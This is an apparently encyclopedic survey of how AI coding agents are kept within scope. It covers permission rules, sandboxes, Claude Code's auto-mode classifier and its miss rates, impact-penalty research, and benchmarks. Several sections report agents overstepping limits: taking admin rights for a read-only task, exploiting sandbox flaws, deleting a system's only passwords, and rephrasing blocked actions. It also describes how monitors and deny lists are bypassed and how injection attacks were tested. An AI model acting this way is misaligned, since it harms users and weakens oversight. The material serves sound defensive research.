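The locality argument holds only if something keeps the agent inside its boundary. For agents that run commands, edit files and send messages, enforcing that boundary is mostly a matter of ordinary computer security. In a 2023 paper on governing agentic systems, OpenAI recommended limiting the actions an agent can take and having a person approve the most consequential ones, and later products do both.

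### Setting a scope in software

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. For instance, an agent that has to read a company's cloud bills should have an account that can't change anything. An agent that sets up permissions itself may ignore this principle. When someone at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Permissions can also remain in place after the task that required them ends. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, includes one on PORTICO, a system that issues a temporary permission for each subtask and revokes it when the subtask ends.

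A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a running command can reach. If the sandbox has no connection to the live database, a mistaken command can't delete the customers' records. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Sandboxes can also have flaws. According to Rashidi, capable models could find and exploit known weaknesses that had been built into sandboxes for a test called SandboxEscapeBench.

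Allow, ask and deny rules sort actions by the text of the command. The rules might let an agent run a project's tests, require it to ask before any command that begins with "git push", which sends code to a shared server, and forbid it to open a file of passwords. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software around the model enforces these rules. Anthropic explains that instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what the software permits.

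Such rules can miss an action they are meant to cover, because the same action can be written in many ways. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" misses a push that names the folder first, as in "git -C folder push". Rashidi reports on a test of 1,709 deny lists from the code-sharing site GitHub. A language model proposed ways around each list, and the researchers ran them in a sandbox to see whether they worked. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile.

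An approval gate helps only if the agent waits for the user's answer before acting. Early versions of Claude Code had a flaw, since fixed, that could let them run code from an untrusted project before the user had said whether to trust it.

Least privilege, sandboxes and rule lists do not show what the user wanted. Permission to delete branches (separate lines of work in a code project) covers a colleague's branch as well as one the user has finished with. Rashidi found that no access-control paper in the survey dealt with harmless-looking actions that nobody had requested. A person or a model has to interpret the request to catch such actions.

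### Rules that the model is trained to follow

In September 2025, OpenAI added two rules for agents to its Model Spec and summarised them in its *Model Release Notes*. Under the first, the assistant should stay within an agreed scope of autonomy, like a consultant with a written scope of work. It may act only where the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to the actions, subgoals and costs. Under the second, it should control and communicate side effects by minimising irreversible actions, disclosing them, preferring reversible methods and causing little disruption.

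Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a laptop. The request implies permission to delete temporary files, but not to buy a cloud storage plan, which would be a new cost. If old videos take up most of the space, the agent could suggest moving them to an external drive, which the user can reverse, before it suggests erasing them.

Neither rule contains a formula. Like an impact measure, "minimal disruption" requires a baseline and a way to compare states, but the model supplies both from its general knowledge of what people mind. This avoids counting trivial changes, such as the movement of air molecules, but nobody can calculate in advance how the model will apply the rule.

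The October 2025 version of the Model Spec also ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own fixed rules above developers' instructions, and those above users' instructions (OpenAI, 2025). Text from web pages and tools has no authority by default, but the same revision let some tool outputs carry implicit authority if following them fits the user's intention and avoids unintended side effects. A project note on how to run its tests might qualify, but a web page telling the agent to email passwords would not. If two fixed rules conflict, the model should do nothing, so the Model Spec, like many impact measures, treats inaction as the safe default.

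In March 2026 OpenAI said it aims for the model to fill in the missing details of a vague request itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. OpenAI mentioned no change to the two rules for agents in its summary of the August 2026 revision.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its released models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training can make a model more likely to stay within its scope, but a check outside the model is still useful when training fails.

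### Approval fatigue

The simplest outside check is to ask the user. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In the debate over low-impact AI, Yudkowsky had worried that human attention would run out, and usage figures suggest that it does. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, then put the figure at 97% in August 2026.

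A high approval rate can result from careful review. If 97 of every 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

Users also remove the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (commands typed directly to the operating system). It reports that 5% allowed any such command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Rashidi notes that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in writing the policy. Nobody had tricked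 these users, but their rules allowed most of the actions that the prompts were meant to catch.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in 2026 as a middle path between constant permission prompts and no checks. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscriptions in August.

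Anthropic built the system in three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately, as do commands that match the user's own narrow allow rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules such as "run any Python program", because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the review.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, since version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code, lets the user inspect and undo them.
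3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter, set to block an action when the result is uncertain. If the filter flags an action, the same model reviews it, reasoning step by step before it decides.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the commands Claude proposes to run, but not Claude's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example through a claim that the user approved the action earlier. It removes the results because they can include files and web pages, where hostile instructions usually appear. A separate program scans that content for attempts to hijack the agent.

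Because the classifier doesn't see Claude's messages or the results of its commands, it can't tell whether Claude looked up a name the user never mentioned, such as "job abc123", or invented it. But when Anthropic added the messages and results, the classifier got worse at catching out-of-scope actions. A version given only the commands missed the fewest such actions, but it also blocked things users had plainly asked for. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier now also reads the project's instruction file, and before a command that might discard unsaved work, it is told whether there is any.

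By default, auto mode trusts only the folder Claude is working in and the servers linked to that project when the session began. Everything else, including the company's other code and cloud storage, counts as external until somebody lists it as trusted. A server that Claude links during the session is not trusted, so Claude can't extend the trust boundary by itself.

Anthropic sorts its default block rules into four groups. The first covers destroying data or sending it outside. The second covers weakening security, such as turning off logs or changing the agent's own permissions. The third covers crossing trust boundaries, such as searching for passwords Claude can use. The fourth protects other people's work and the reviews that protect it, and covers live releases and jobs that Claude didn't start.

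Most of these blocks no longer apply if the user's message describes the exact action. The table sorts common actions by the rules in force in November 2026.

| What auto mode does | Actions |
|---|---|
| Runs them without review | Reading and editing files in the project; running tests under a narrow allow rule |
| Reviews them and normally allows them | Installing packages the project already lists; read-only web requests; pushing to any ordinary branch of the project; deleting jobs Claude started in the same session |
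| Blocks them unless the user names the action | Overwriting the history on a shared server (a force-push); releasing software to live users; discarding unsaved work; mass deletion in cloud storage; merging a proposed change that nobody has approved |
| Blocks them even if the user asks | Sending the project's code or secrets to an outside destination |

The rules at first blocked pushes straight to the shared main branch. Anthropic now allows them by default, though the classifier still checks their content and the server may have its own restrictions. On an unprotected project, Claude can therefore put its own work directly on the main branch, but it can't merge a proposed change that no person has reviewed. A team that wants to approve every push can add an ask rule.

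The second tier depends on edits staying local until someone looks at them. But an edit to a script can have remote effects later, for example if the project's release system runs it and sends a password elsewhere. So when Claude commits or pushes a change, the classifier checks what the change would do when it runs.

### "Clean up old branches"

In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". A branch can exist on the user's computer, the shared server, or both. Claude listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match some of their names, and issued a command to delete the matching branches.

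In auto mode, the command to list the branches runs because it changes nothing. The deletion is a shell command outside the first two tiers, so it goes to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's four-word request and the command, but not the list of branches, so it can't check whether the branches are old or who owns them. It can identify the deletion as destructive and hard to undo, and the request as possibly covering only the branches on the user's own computer. Under the default rules, the request doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch, so the classifier blocks the command.

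Claude could then show the user the matching branches and ask which to delete. If the user replies "delete login-test and old-menu from the server", they have named both the action and its targets, so the same kind of command can go ahead. Anthropic says an approval like this normally covers one action, so Claude couldn't use it next week to delete other branches.

A reachability penalty would score the deletion the same before and after the user's reply, because the effect on the server is identical, but the classifier's decision changes because the authorisation has changed. The classifier also blocks the batch deletion even if every branch is obsolete, because it cannot verify this.

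A person asked to clean up branches might check which ones the user meant. Claude is less likely to do so in auto mode, which encourages it to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. The classifier then has to catch a misunderstanding that a question would have prevented.

Users can also narrow the agent's scope in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until that person lifts the restriction. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so it may be lost if the software shortens a long session and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for actions that must never happen.

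### What follows a denial

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude is told the reason and instructed to look for a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary permission prompts again. Anthropic originally ended unattended runs at this point because they have no user to prompt, but under the rules of November 2026 the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues.

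Letting the agent continue is risky if it can rephrase a blocked action until one version passes. If the classifier misses 17% of out-of-scope attempts and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of three passes is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. For ten attempts, it is 84%. Real attempts at the same action are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are probably too high, but they still show why a limit on attempts matters.

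Auto mode also faces a version of Armstrong's subagent problem, in which a robot escapes its penalty by building a second robot. Claude can hand part of a job to another copy of itself. Inside that copy, Claude's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so even an unauthorised task looks authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before Claude hands it over, applies the same rules to every action the copy takes, and reviews the copy's work at the end. The default rules also block Claude from starting an agent that runs without approvals or a sandbox. These rules treat a helper's actions the same way as Claude's, unlike a formula based on the agent's own abilities.

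### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the original system on three sets of actions. The first had 10,000 actions from its employees' normal work. The second had 52 real out-of-scope actions, from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. For the third, the company generated 1,000 attempts to send data outside.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Out-of-scope actions missed | Generated data leaks missed |
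|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the number of wrongly blocked actions from 850 to about 40, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. If one action in 1,000 were out of scope, 10,000 actions would include ten such cases, and the classifier would block about eight of them along with 40 ordinary actions. Five in six blocks would still be false alarms, which is one reason to return a denial to Claude instead of interrupting the user each time.

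The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. Even with a random sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. This sample was not random, because it included only actions that somebody had noticed, and mistakes that nobody noticed might also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic has since changed the rules and the underlying model, so the current rate may differ.

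In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push. In other cases it treated approval of one action as covering a later, similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

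The remaining errors therefore concern interpreting what people mean, which is also the hardest part of defining a scope. Anthropic considers auto mode much safer for users who would otherwise skip every check, but arguably worse for those who read each command carefully. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### People compared with the classifier

To measure how many users read each command carefully, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, and the research company recorded each tester's answer.

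The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have helped very little. Neither stopped the remaining 110. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because the testers should have refused every one of these commands.

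However, the testers may have been less careful than developers working on their own projects, because the code wasn't theirs and they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas most of the classifier's known misses involve an ambiguous request. So although the study shows that a bored reviewer misses obvious dangers, it doesn't show that the classifier judges a user's intentions better than the user does.

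Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, with 7 standing for damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference persisted at every level of severity.

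These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often each mode gets flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. The true flagging rates could just as well favour auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work. The grader was also a model, and may misjudge what counts as a request in some of the same ways as the classifier.

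Anthropic ran or commissioned all these comparisons and has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The controlled study is the strongest because the testers and the classifier were given the same commands.

### Tests by outside companies

Two outside companies tested auto mode with or for Anthropic, both against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again on others that Anthropic never had access to. Anthropic reports that the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7% across both sets. The classifier also improved on the unseen set, where it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and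 began to miss about 2% of those it had caught before.

The other company, Trajectory Labs, compared auto mode with Auto-review, the corresponding mode in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It prepared 72 scenarios in which an attacker tries to take over the agent through outside text, and ran each ten times.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
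|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without help, so little can be learned from this test about how much auto mode adds. The benefit of a reviewer is much clearer for Codex, where the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so they might have been less suited to either company's newer models. Trajectory Labs also replaced both companies' browser tools with an identical one, which left out any protection built into the original tools. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

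## Impact penalties for language-model agents (2025–2026)

Auto mode's classifier decides whether an action may run, but it doesn't score the change the action makes. An impact penalty would, but the older formulas require three things that language-model agents lack.

Relative reachability compares states one by one, so it needs a list of them, and a coding agent's state includes every file on the computer and every server the agent can reach. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) needs a Q-value for every action under every auxiliary reward. Its gridworld agents had only five actions, but a language-model agent writes its actions as text. A command of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms.

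The third is an obvious no-op. A robot can stand still for one step, but a coding agent that runs no command might be asking a question, handing back unfinished work or leaving the user without a reply, and each of these affects the user differently.

### Low impact as the fourth of five objectives

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an assistant five objectives, in descending order of priority: wait for a person's approval, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, have little impact, and do its task well.

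The low-impact objective adapts AUP to an assistant that can't observe the whole state. The assistant has a belief b, which gives the probability of each possible state, and it predicts the belief b′ that it would hold after an action. The designer supplies k auxiliary utilities u_i, each between 0 and 1. The low-impact score is

U₄ = −(1/k) · Σ | E_b[u_i(S)] − E_b′[u_i(S)] |

For example, suppose one of four auxiliary utilities is 1 if a backup exists and 0 if not. If an action lowers the assistant's confidence that the backup exists from 0.9 to 0.5 and doesn't affect the other three utilities, the penalty is 0.4/4 = 0.1.

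This formula needs no Q-values because each u_i scores a state directly, instead of measuring how well the assistant could pursue a goal from there. The formula therefore registers a lost ability only if the designer writes a utility for that ability. The no-op appears only inside the calculation, as an imaginary action that leaves the state as it is. The formula thus compares the future with the present, so it can penalise the assistant for changes that other people make. If a colleague is about to delete an old file, the assistant can keep its penalty at zero by stopping the colleague. Krakovna and colleagues had used inaction baselines to prevent this kind of interference.

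To enforce the order of priority, Nayebi adds up the five scores with weights α₁ to α₅. If the task score lies between −B and B, the weight on low impact must satisfy

α₄ > (2B/c) · α₅

where c is the penalty at which caution has to win. With B at 1 and c at 0.05, α₄ must be more than 40 times α₅. An action with a penalty of 0.05 then loses more than 2 points, and better task performance can never make up more than 2. Weights of 64, 43, 42, 41 and 1 meet this condition and the others. But an action with a penalty of 0.01 loses only 0.41 points, which a better result could outweigh, so c must be as small as the smallest penalty that matters.

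### What the proofs cover

For a single round, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and has a low-impact penalty of zero. Within those limits, it does the task as well as possible. A penalty of zero means that no auxiliary utility changes in expectation, so a cooking agent could not break eggs if one of its auxiliary utilities counted unbroken eggs. The proof works for any choice of auxiliary utilities, so it does not show that they cover what people care about.

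Because waiting comes first, this assistant asks before every action, an arrangement that led to approval fatigue in Claude Code. A further result is that the person will not be worse off on average if switching the assistant off does no harm on average and the person refuses every action that looks worse than not acting. Anthropic's study of approval prompts suggests that people often fail to refuse such actions.

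A real assistant would have to learn the five scores from data and would make mistakes in both scoring and planning. For one round, the probability of a failure is at most proportional to the size of these errors. The bound for many rounds is much weaker. It holds only if three safety margins exceed a quantity that grows with the discount γ. Both the margins and this quantity depend on the weights, and no choice of weights meets the condition unless γ is below 1/11. Even with γ at 0.09, where a reward two rounds away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, the bound for ten rounds contains a factor of more than two billion. The theorem therefore offers almost no assurance about an agent that plans ahead over a long job.

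Armstrong had used subagents to get around AUP. Nayebi handles them by assuming that the assistant copies all five objectives into every subagent it starts. If an attacker changes those objectives, no program can decide in every case whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, though a checker can efficiently test a limited number of steps. The main text contains no experiments. Nayebi suggests estimating the low-impact score from a model's internal representations and acknowledges that agents working for hours with tools will need richer training data.

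### Overseers and an adjustable penalty weight

In May 2026, Overman and Bayati, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced Q-values with the opinions of other models. A main agent considers a few candidate actions and gives each a score U. One candidate is always a cautious default, a₀, such as handing the job back. A group of overseers also scores every candidate. An overseer can be a weaker model, a simple rule or anything else that produces a number. If q_i(a) is overseer i's score for action a, the penalty is

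Δ(a) = Σ | q_i(a) − q_i(a₀) |

and the agent takes the candidate with the highest U(a) − λ · Δ(a).

This looks like the AUP formula with the default in place of the no-op, but the penalty measures whatever the overseers score, which might be coding style rather than what the agent could achieve. Because the formula uses absolute values, it penalizes an action as much for scoring above the default as for scoring the same amount below it. Suppose ten overseers each give the default 0.6, a careful repair 0.9 and a dangerous one 0.3, where higher means safer. Both repairs get a penalty of 3, even though the overseers rate the careful one as safer.

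The designer doesn't choose λ. After each step, the method updates it:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η · (ℓ_t − α)

Here ℓ_t is the harm observed at step t (from 0 to 1), α is the target rate of harm, and η is the step size. With η at 0.5 and α at 5%, one harm raises λ by 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 and one safe step lowers it by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so it takes 19 safe steps to cancel one harm.

Suppose the agent can choose between the default and a harmful shortcut at every step. The shortcut scores 0.6 more than the default and has a penalty of 1.5, so the default wins once λ reaches 0.4. If λ starts at 0, the agent takes the shortcut and λ rises to 0.475. The agent then takes the default four times, which lowers λ to 0.375, and takes the shortcut again. This raises λ to 0.85, and 19 default steps bring it back to 0.375. From then on, the agent does harm once every 20 steps, which is exactly the 5% target. It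 never learns to avoid the shortcut, because each run of default steps lowers λ below 0.4 again.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm over the first n steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent takes the default in every situation. In the example, the second term is 1.8/n, so the average over 100 steps can't exceed 6.8%. The actual figure is 6%. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary.

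The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, a default that is harmless in every situation, and a penalty above zero for every other candidate. The last condition depends on the overseers' scores, and if the overseers score a harmful action the same as the default, no λ can stop it. If the shortcut's scores differed from the default's by only 0.01 in total, λ would have to reach 60, which would take 127 harmful steps in a row.

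### A limit on how often, not how bad

The update also depends on somebody noticing the harm. If a judge overlooks half of all harms at random, the true rate could settle at 10% while the recorded rate stays at 5%. Late discovery matters less, because the bound grows by only D/n if every harm is discovered within D steps.

A target rate suits small, frequent mistakes. At a target of 1%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day may do harm ten times a day. Since no single harm can count for more than 1, 19 harmless steps at the 5% target would cancel the effect on λ of even deleting a company's only customer database. Setting the target to 0 would stop λ from ever falling and so limit the total harm, but each harm would push the agent permanently closer to the default. λ would still rise only after the damage, whereas a permission classifier tries to stop the first harmful action. Overman and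 Bayati accept that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and describe it as a complement to checks on individual actions.

### What the overseers added

The first experiment used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems from GitHub with tests to check each fix. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, and in about half the cases the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The default was the patch that took the least work. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after reading it alongside four random files from the project.

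The last column of the table gives a baseline for comparison, calculated from the other results. It assumes that a designer ignores the overseers and chooses at random between the thorough patch and the default, picking the thorough patch just often enough to produce the same rate of flaws.

| Target | Chosen patches with a hidden flaw | Problems solved | Problems solved by the random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
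| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flaws stays close to the target, as the theorem predicts, which is good evidence that the controller works. But the update rule produces this result even with bad overseers, as long as their scores differ at all from those for the default. Better overseers would let the agent solve more problems at the same rate of flaws. Here the agent beats the random mix by at most four problems out of 300, so the experiment is weak evidence that these overseers could recognise a hidden flaw.

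The controller's speed is a clearer advantage. In another test, the researchers raised the share of thorough patches that had a flaw from 20% to 80% partway through. After the increase, the method chose flawed patches for 6.1% of the problems, against a target of 5%. A majority vote of the overseers, with a threshold that also adjusted over time, chose them for 18.2%.

The second experiment used two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices such as stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each scoring the options on one criterion (harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness or trust). In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a target of 10% reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 10.9% and the average reward from 54.0 to 49.0. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced violations from 30.0% to 8.2% and the reward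 from 435 to 332. A random mix with the same violation rate would have earned about 301, so the overseers seem to have helped more in this game. However, rewards varied a lot between runs.

These games have no option to do nothing. Overman and Bayati therefore defined the default as the option with the fewest violations, and had a model count the violations in every option beforehand. A designer who had such a count could forbid the worse options, so the test provides little evidence about harms that nobody can identify in advance.

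They also compared the method with ordinary AUP in a grid where wildlife is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The overseers here were true Q-values, one for each species. When both methods harmed wildlife on about 23% of steps, the agent with the adjustable weight earned 70 points and the agent with a fixed λ of 0.2 earned 62. In a winter trial, the agent with the fixed weight once waited 33 steps in the same place. The agent with the adjustable weight explored almost twice as many squares, but it also did more harm in that trial (55 against 19).

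### Prompting an agent to map the consequences

Overseers and agents can flag only the effects they foresee. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have the agent draw a causal influence diagram before it acts. Everitt and colleagues had used such diagrams to analyse an agent's incentives from outside, whereas here the agent reads the diagram as part of its prompt.

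The model first builds the diagram from the user's request and the list of available actions. It adds nodes for its decisions, outside factors and outcomes such as "privacy violation", and a program checks the result for loops and disconnected parts. Before each action, the agent finds its place in the diagram and reasons about what could follow. Afterwards, it can add what it has just learned.

In one test, a user asked a phone agent to share the latest text message, which turned out to contain a verification code. GPT-4o explained the risk and asked for consent when it was given the diagram. With an existing safety prompt instead, it said that such information should stay private but shared the message.

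With the diagram, GPT-4o refused 80.0% of 35 high-risk tasks from MobileSafetyBench, about three times the rate with the earlier safety prompt. It refused only 37.1% when the researchers didn't let it update the diagram. Many risks on a phone appear only after the agent has opened a message. In RedCode-Exec, a set of 4,050 harmful-code tests, the danger is usually visible from the start, and updating the diagram made almost no difference. GPT-4o refused 46.9% of these tests with the diagram and 30.8% with the earlier prompt, but 41.8% of the attacks still succeeded.

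Many of these tests involve harmful requests rather than side effects of a harmless task, so the phone results are more relevant here. Caution lowered success on low-risk phone tasks by up to 14% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly because the agents asked for consent before reading messages. Each action also cost about three times as much to generate, though a cheaper model could draw the diagrams for the code tests with similar results. The agent's predictions are limited by the quality of the underlying model. After reading hostile instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5 sometimes added wrong nodes to their diagrams. Hahm and colleagues tested only models from 2024, so it is unclear how much a diagram would improve on what newer models can predict without one.

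### Training an agent on what its tools change

The designer can also declare each tool's effects instead of leaving the agent to guess them. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office called EffectWorld, in which every tool has one of four labels. A "pure" tool only calculates, a "read" tool looks something up, a "write" tool makes a change that the user can later correct, and a "destructive" tool does something permanent. Sending an email counts as destructive because the user can't undo what the recipients have learned from it. Each tool also lists the resources it reads and changes.

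These labels are a coarse deviation measure, and a program can check them without a list of states. The program replays the agent's actions and applies three rules: the agent must get the user's confirmation before a destructive action, read an item before changing it, and not repeat an action that takes effect again each time, such as sending an email. A task also fails if anything outside its goal has changed.

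Kovalenko and Redchych trained small open models on about 6,000 correct examples from the office and 15,000 public examples of tool use. They then tested the models on new kinds of office task and on an online shop whose tools were not in the training data. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Rule violations per office task | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive actions in 547 shop tasks |
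|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 74.4% | 7 |
| Correct examples | 0.004 | 82.6% | 24 |
| Same, with effects written into tool descriptions | 0.008 | 83.9% | 19 |
| Same, plus declining when a tool is missing | 0.000 | 77.9% | 42 |
| Same, plus declining when no offered tool fits | 0.004 | 73.9% | 64 |
| Correct examples, then choosing between good and bad actions | 0.000 | 67.1% | 5 |

In the office, training almost eliminated violations. In the shop, the model trained on correct examples completed more tasks than the untrained model but made more than three times as many payments, cancellations and refunds without asking. It had apparently learned to confirm before using particular office tools rather than before permanent actions in general. The first models never saw the effect labels, which only the checking program used. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions and renaming the tools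 in a third of the office examples only reduced unconfirmed actions from 24 to 19.

The method in the last row trains the model to prefer a good action over a bad one at the same point in a task. It produced the fewest unconfirmed actions, but the model completed fewer shop tasks than it did without training. In the three other small models, correct examples also raised the number of unconfirmed actions, from 1 or 2 to between 6 and 45.

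These models have at most 4 billion parameters, and the best plan for an office task takes only about two actions, so larger models on longer jobs may behave differently. The simulated user also approves every proposal it recognises, including one to delete the wrong meeting. The checker counts that deletion as confirmed, though the task still fails.

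## How often agents leave their scope in tests and in use (2025–2026)

In EffectWorld, every tool has a label for what it changes, so a program can check the agent's actions against fixed rules. Commands on an ordinary computer have no such labels, and whether an agent may delete a file depends on what the user asked for. Qu and colleagues published a test for this situation in May 2026. They count an action as out of scope if the request doesn't authorise it and it either changes something or reads from a place marked as sensitive. An agent therefore stays in scope if it plans to delete a colleague's file but doesn't, or if it reads ordinary files nobody mentioned.

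### Ordinary requests with traps in the files

The benchmark has 500 scenarios covering 24 kinds of violation. Each scenario consists of a harmless request, a folder of files and a set of traps, which are fixed rules that fire if, for instance, a certain file has disappeared. To check that careful agents set off fewer traps, the researchers scripted a cautious, a moderate and an overeager agent. They kept a scenario only if the cautious agent set off fewer traps than the overeager one, and only if an agent could finish the task without setting off any.

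They then made about 7,500 runs with six models in four coding products: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. The runs measured what the agents did when no permission classifier, such as the one in auto mode, could stop them.

In one scenario, an untidy folder holds the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four products deleted them. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files and still passed the check that the junk was gone, so a benchmark that scores only task completion would have counted this as a success.

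### What a stated scope can hide

The wording of a request can hide this behaviour. In a pilot study, Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, differing only in whether they included a paragraph stating what the user consented to. The table shows how often Claude Code went out of scope with each of three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
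| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

If a request says that the agent may delete temporary files but must leave anything containing passwords, the agent only has to compare each file with that instruction, and it could do so without understanding why the passwords matter. A test that includes such instructions, which users seldom write, measures whether an agent follows a written boundary, but not whether it can work out an unwritten one. An agent can score perfectly on the first and poorly on the second, as GLM-4.6 did.

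The size of the effect is less certain. The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% comes from 13 of 76 scenarios, which the researchers chose by hand. When they repeated the MiniMax test without the statement, using a different random seed, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the full benchmark, which also varies the files, the distractions and the style of the request, GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 14.4% of scenarios when the scope was not stated and 11.8% when it was stated explicitly. That difference could easily be due to chance. Stating the scope may therefore help much less in varied work than in the pilot.

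### The software around the model

The full benchmark showed larger differences between products. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI act freely by default, while OpenHands asks before it continues.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
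| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The products that act freely went out of scope in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, and OpenHands in 0.2% to 4.5%. Sonnet 4.6 had both the highest rate in the table and one of the lowest, so a model's rate in one product is a poor guide to its rate in another. OpenHands also completed the most tasks, so its caution didn't reduce the amount of work it finished here.

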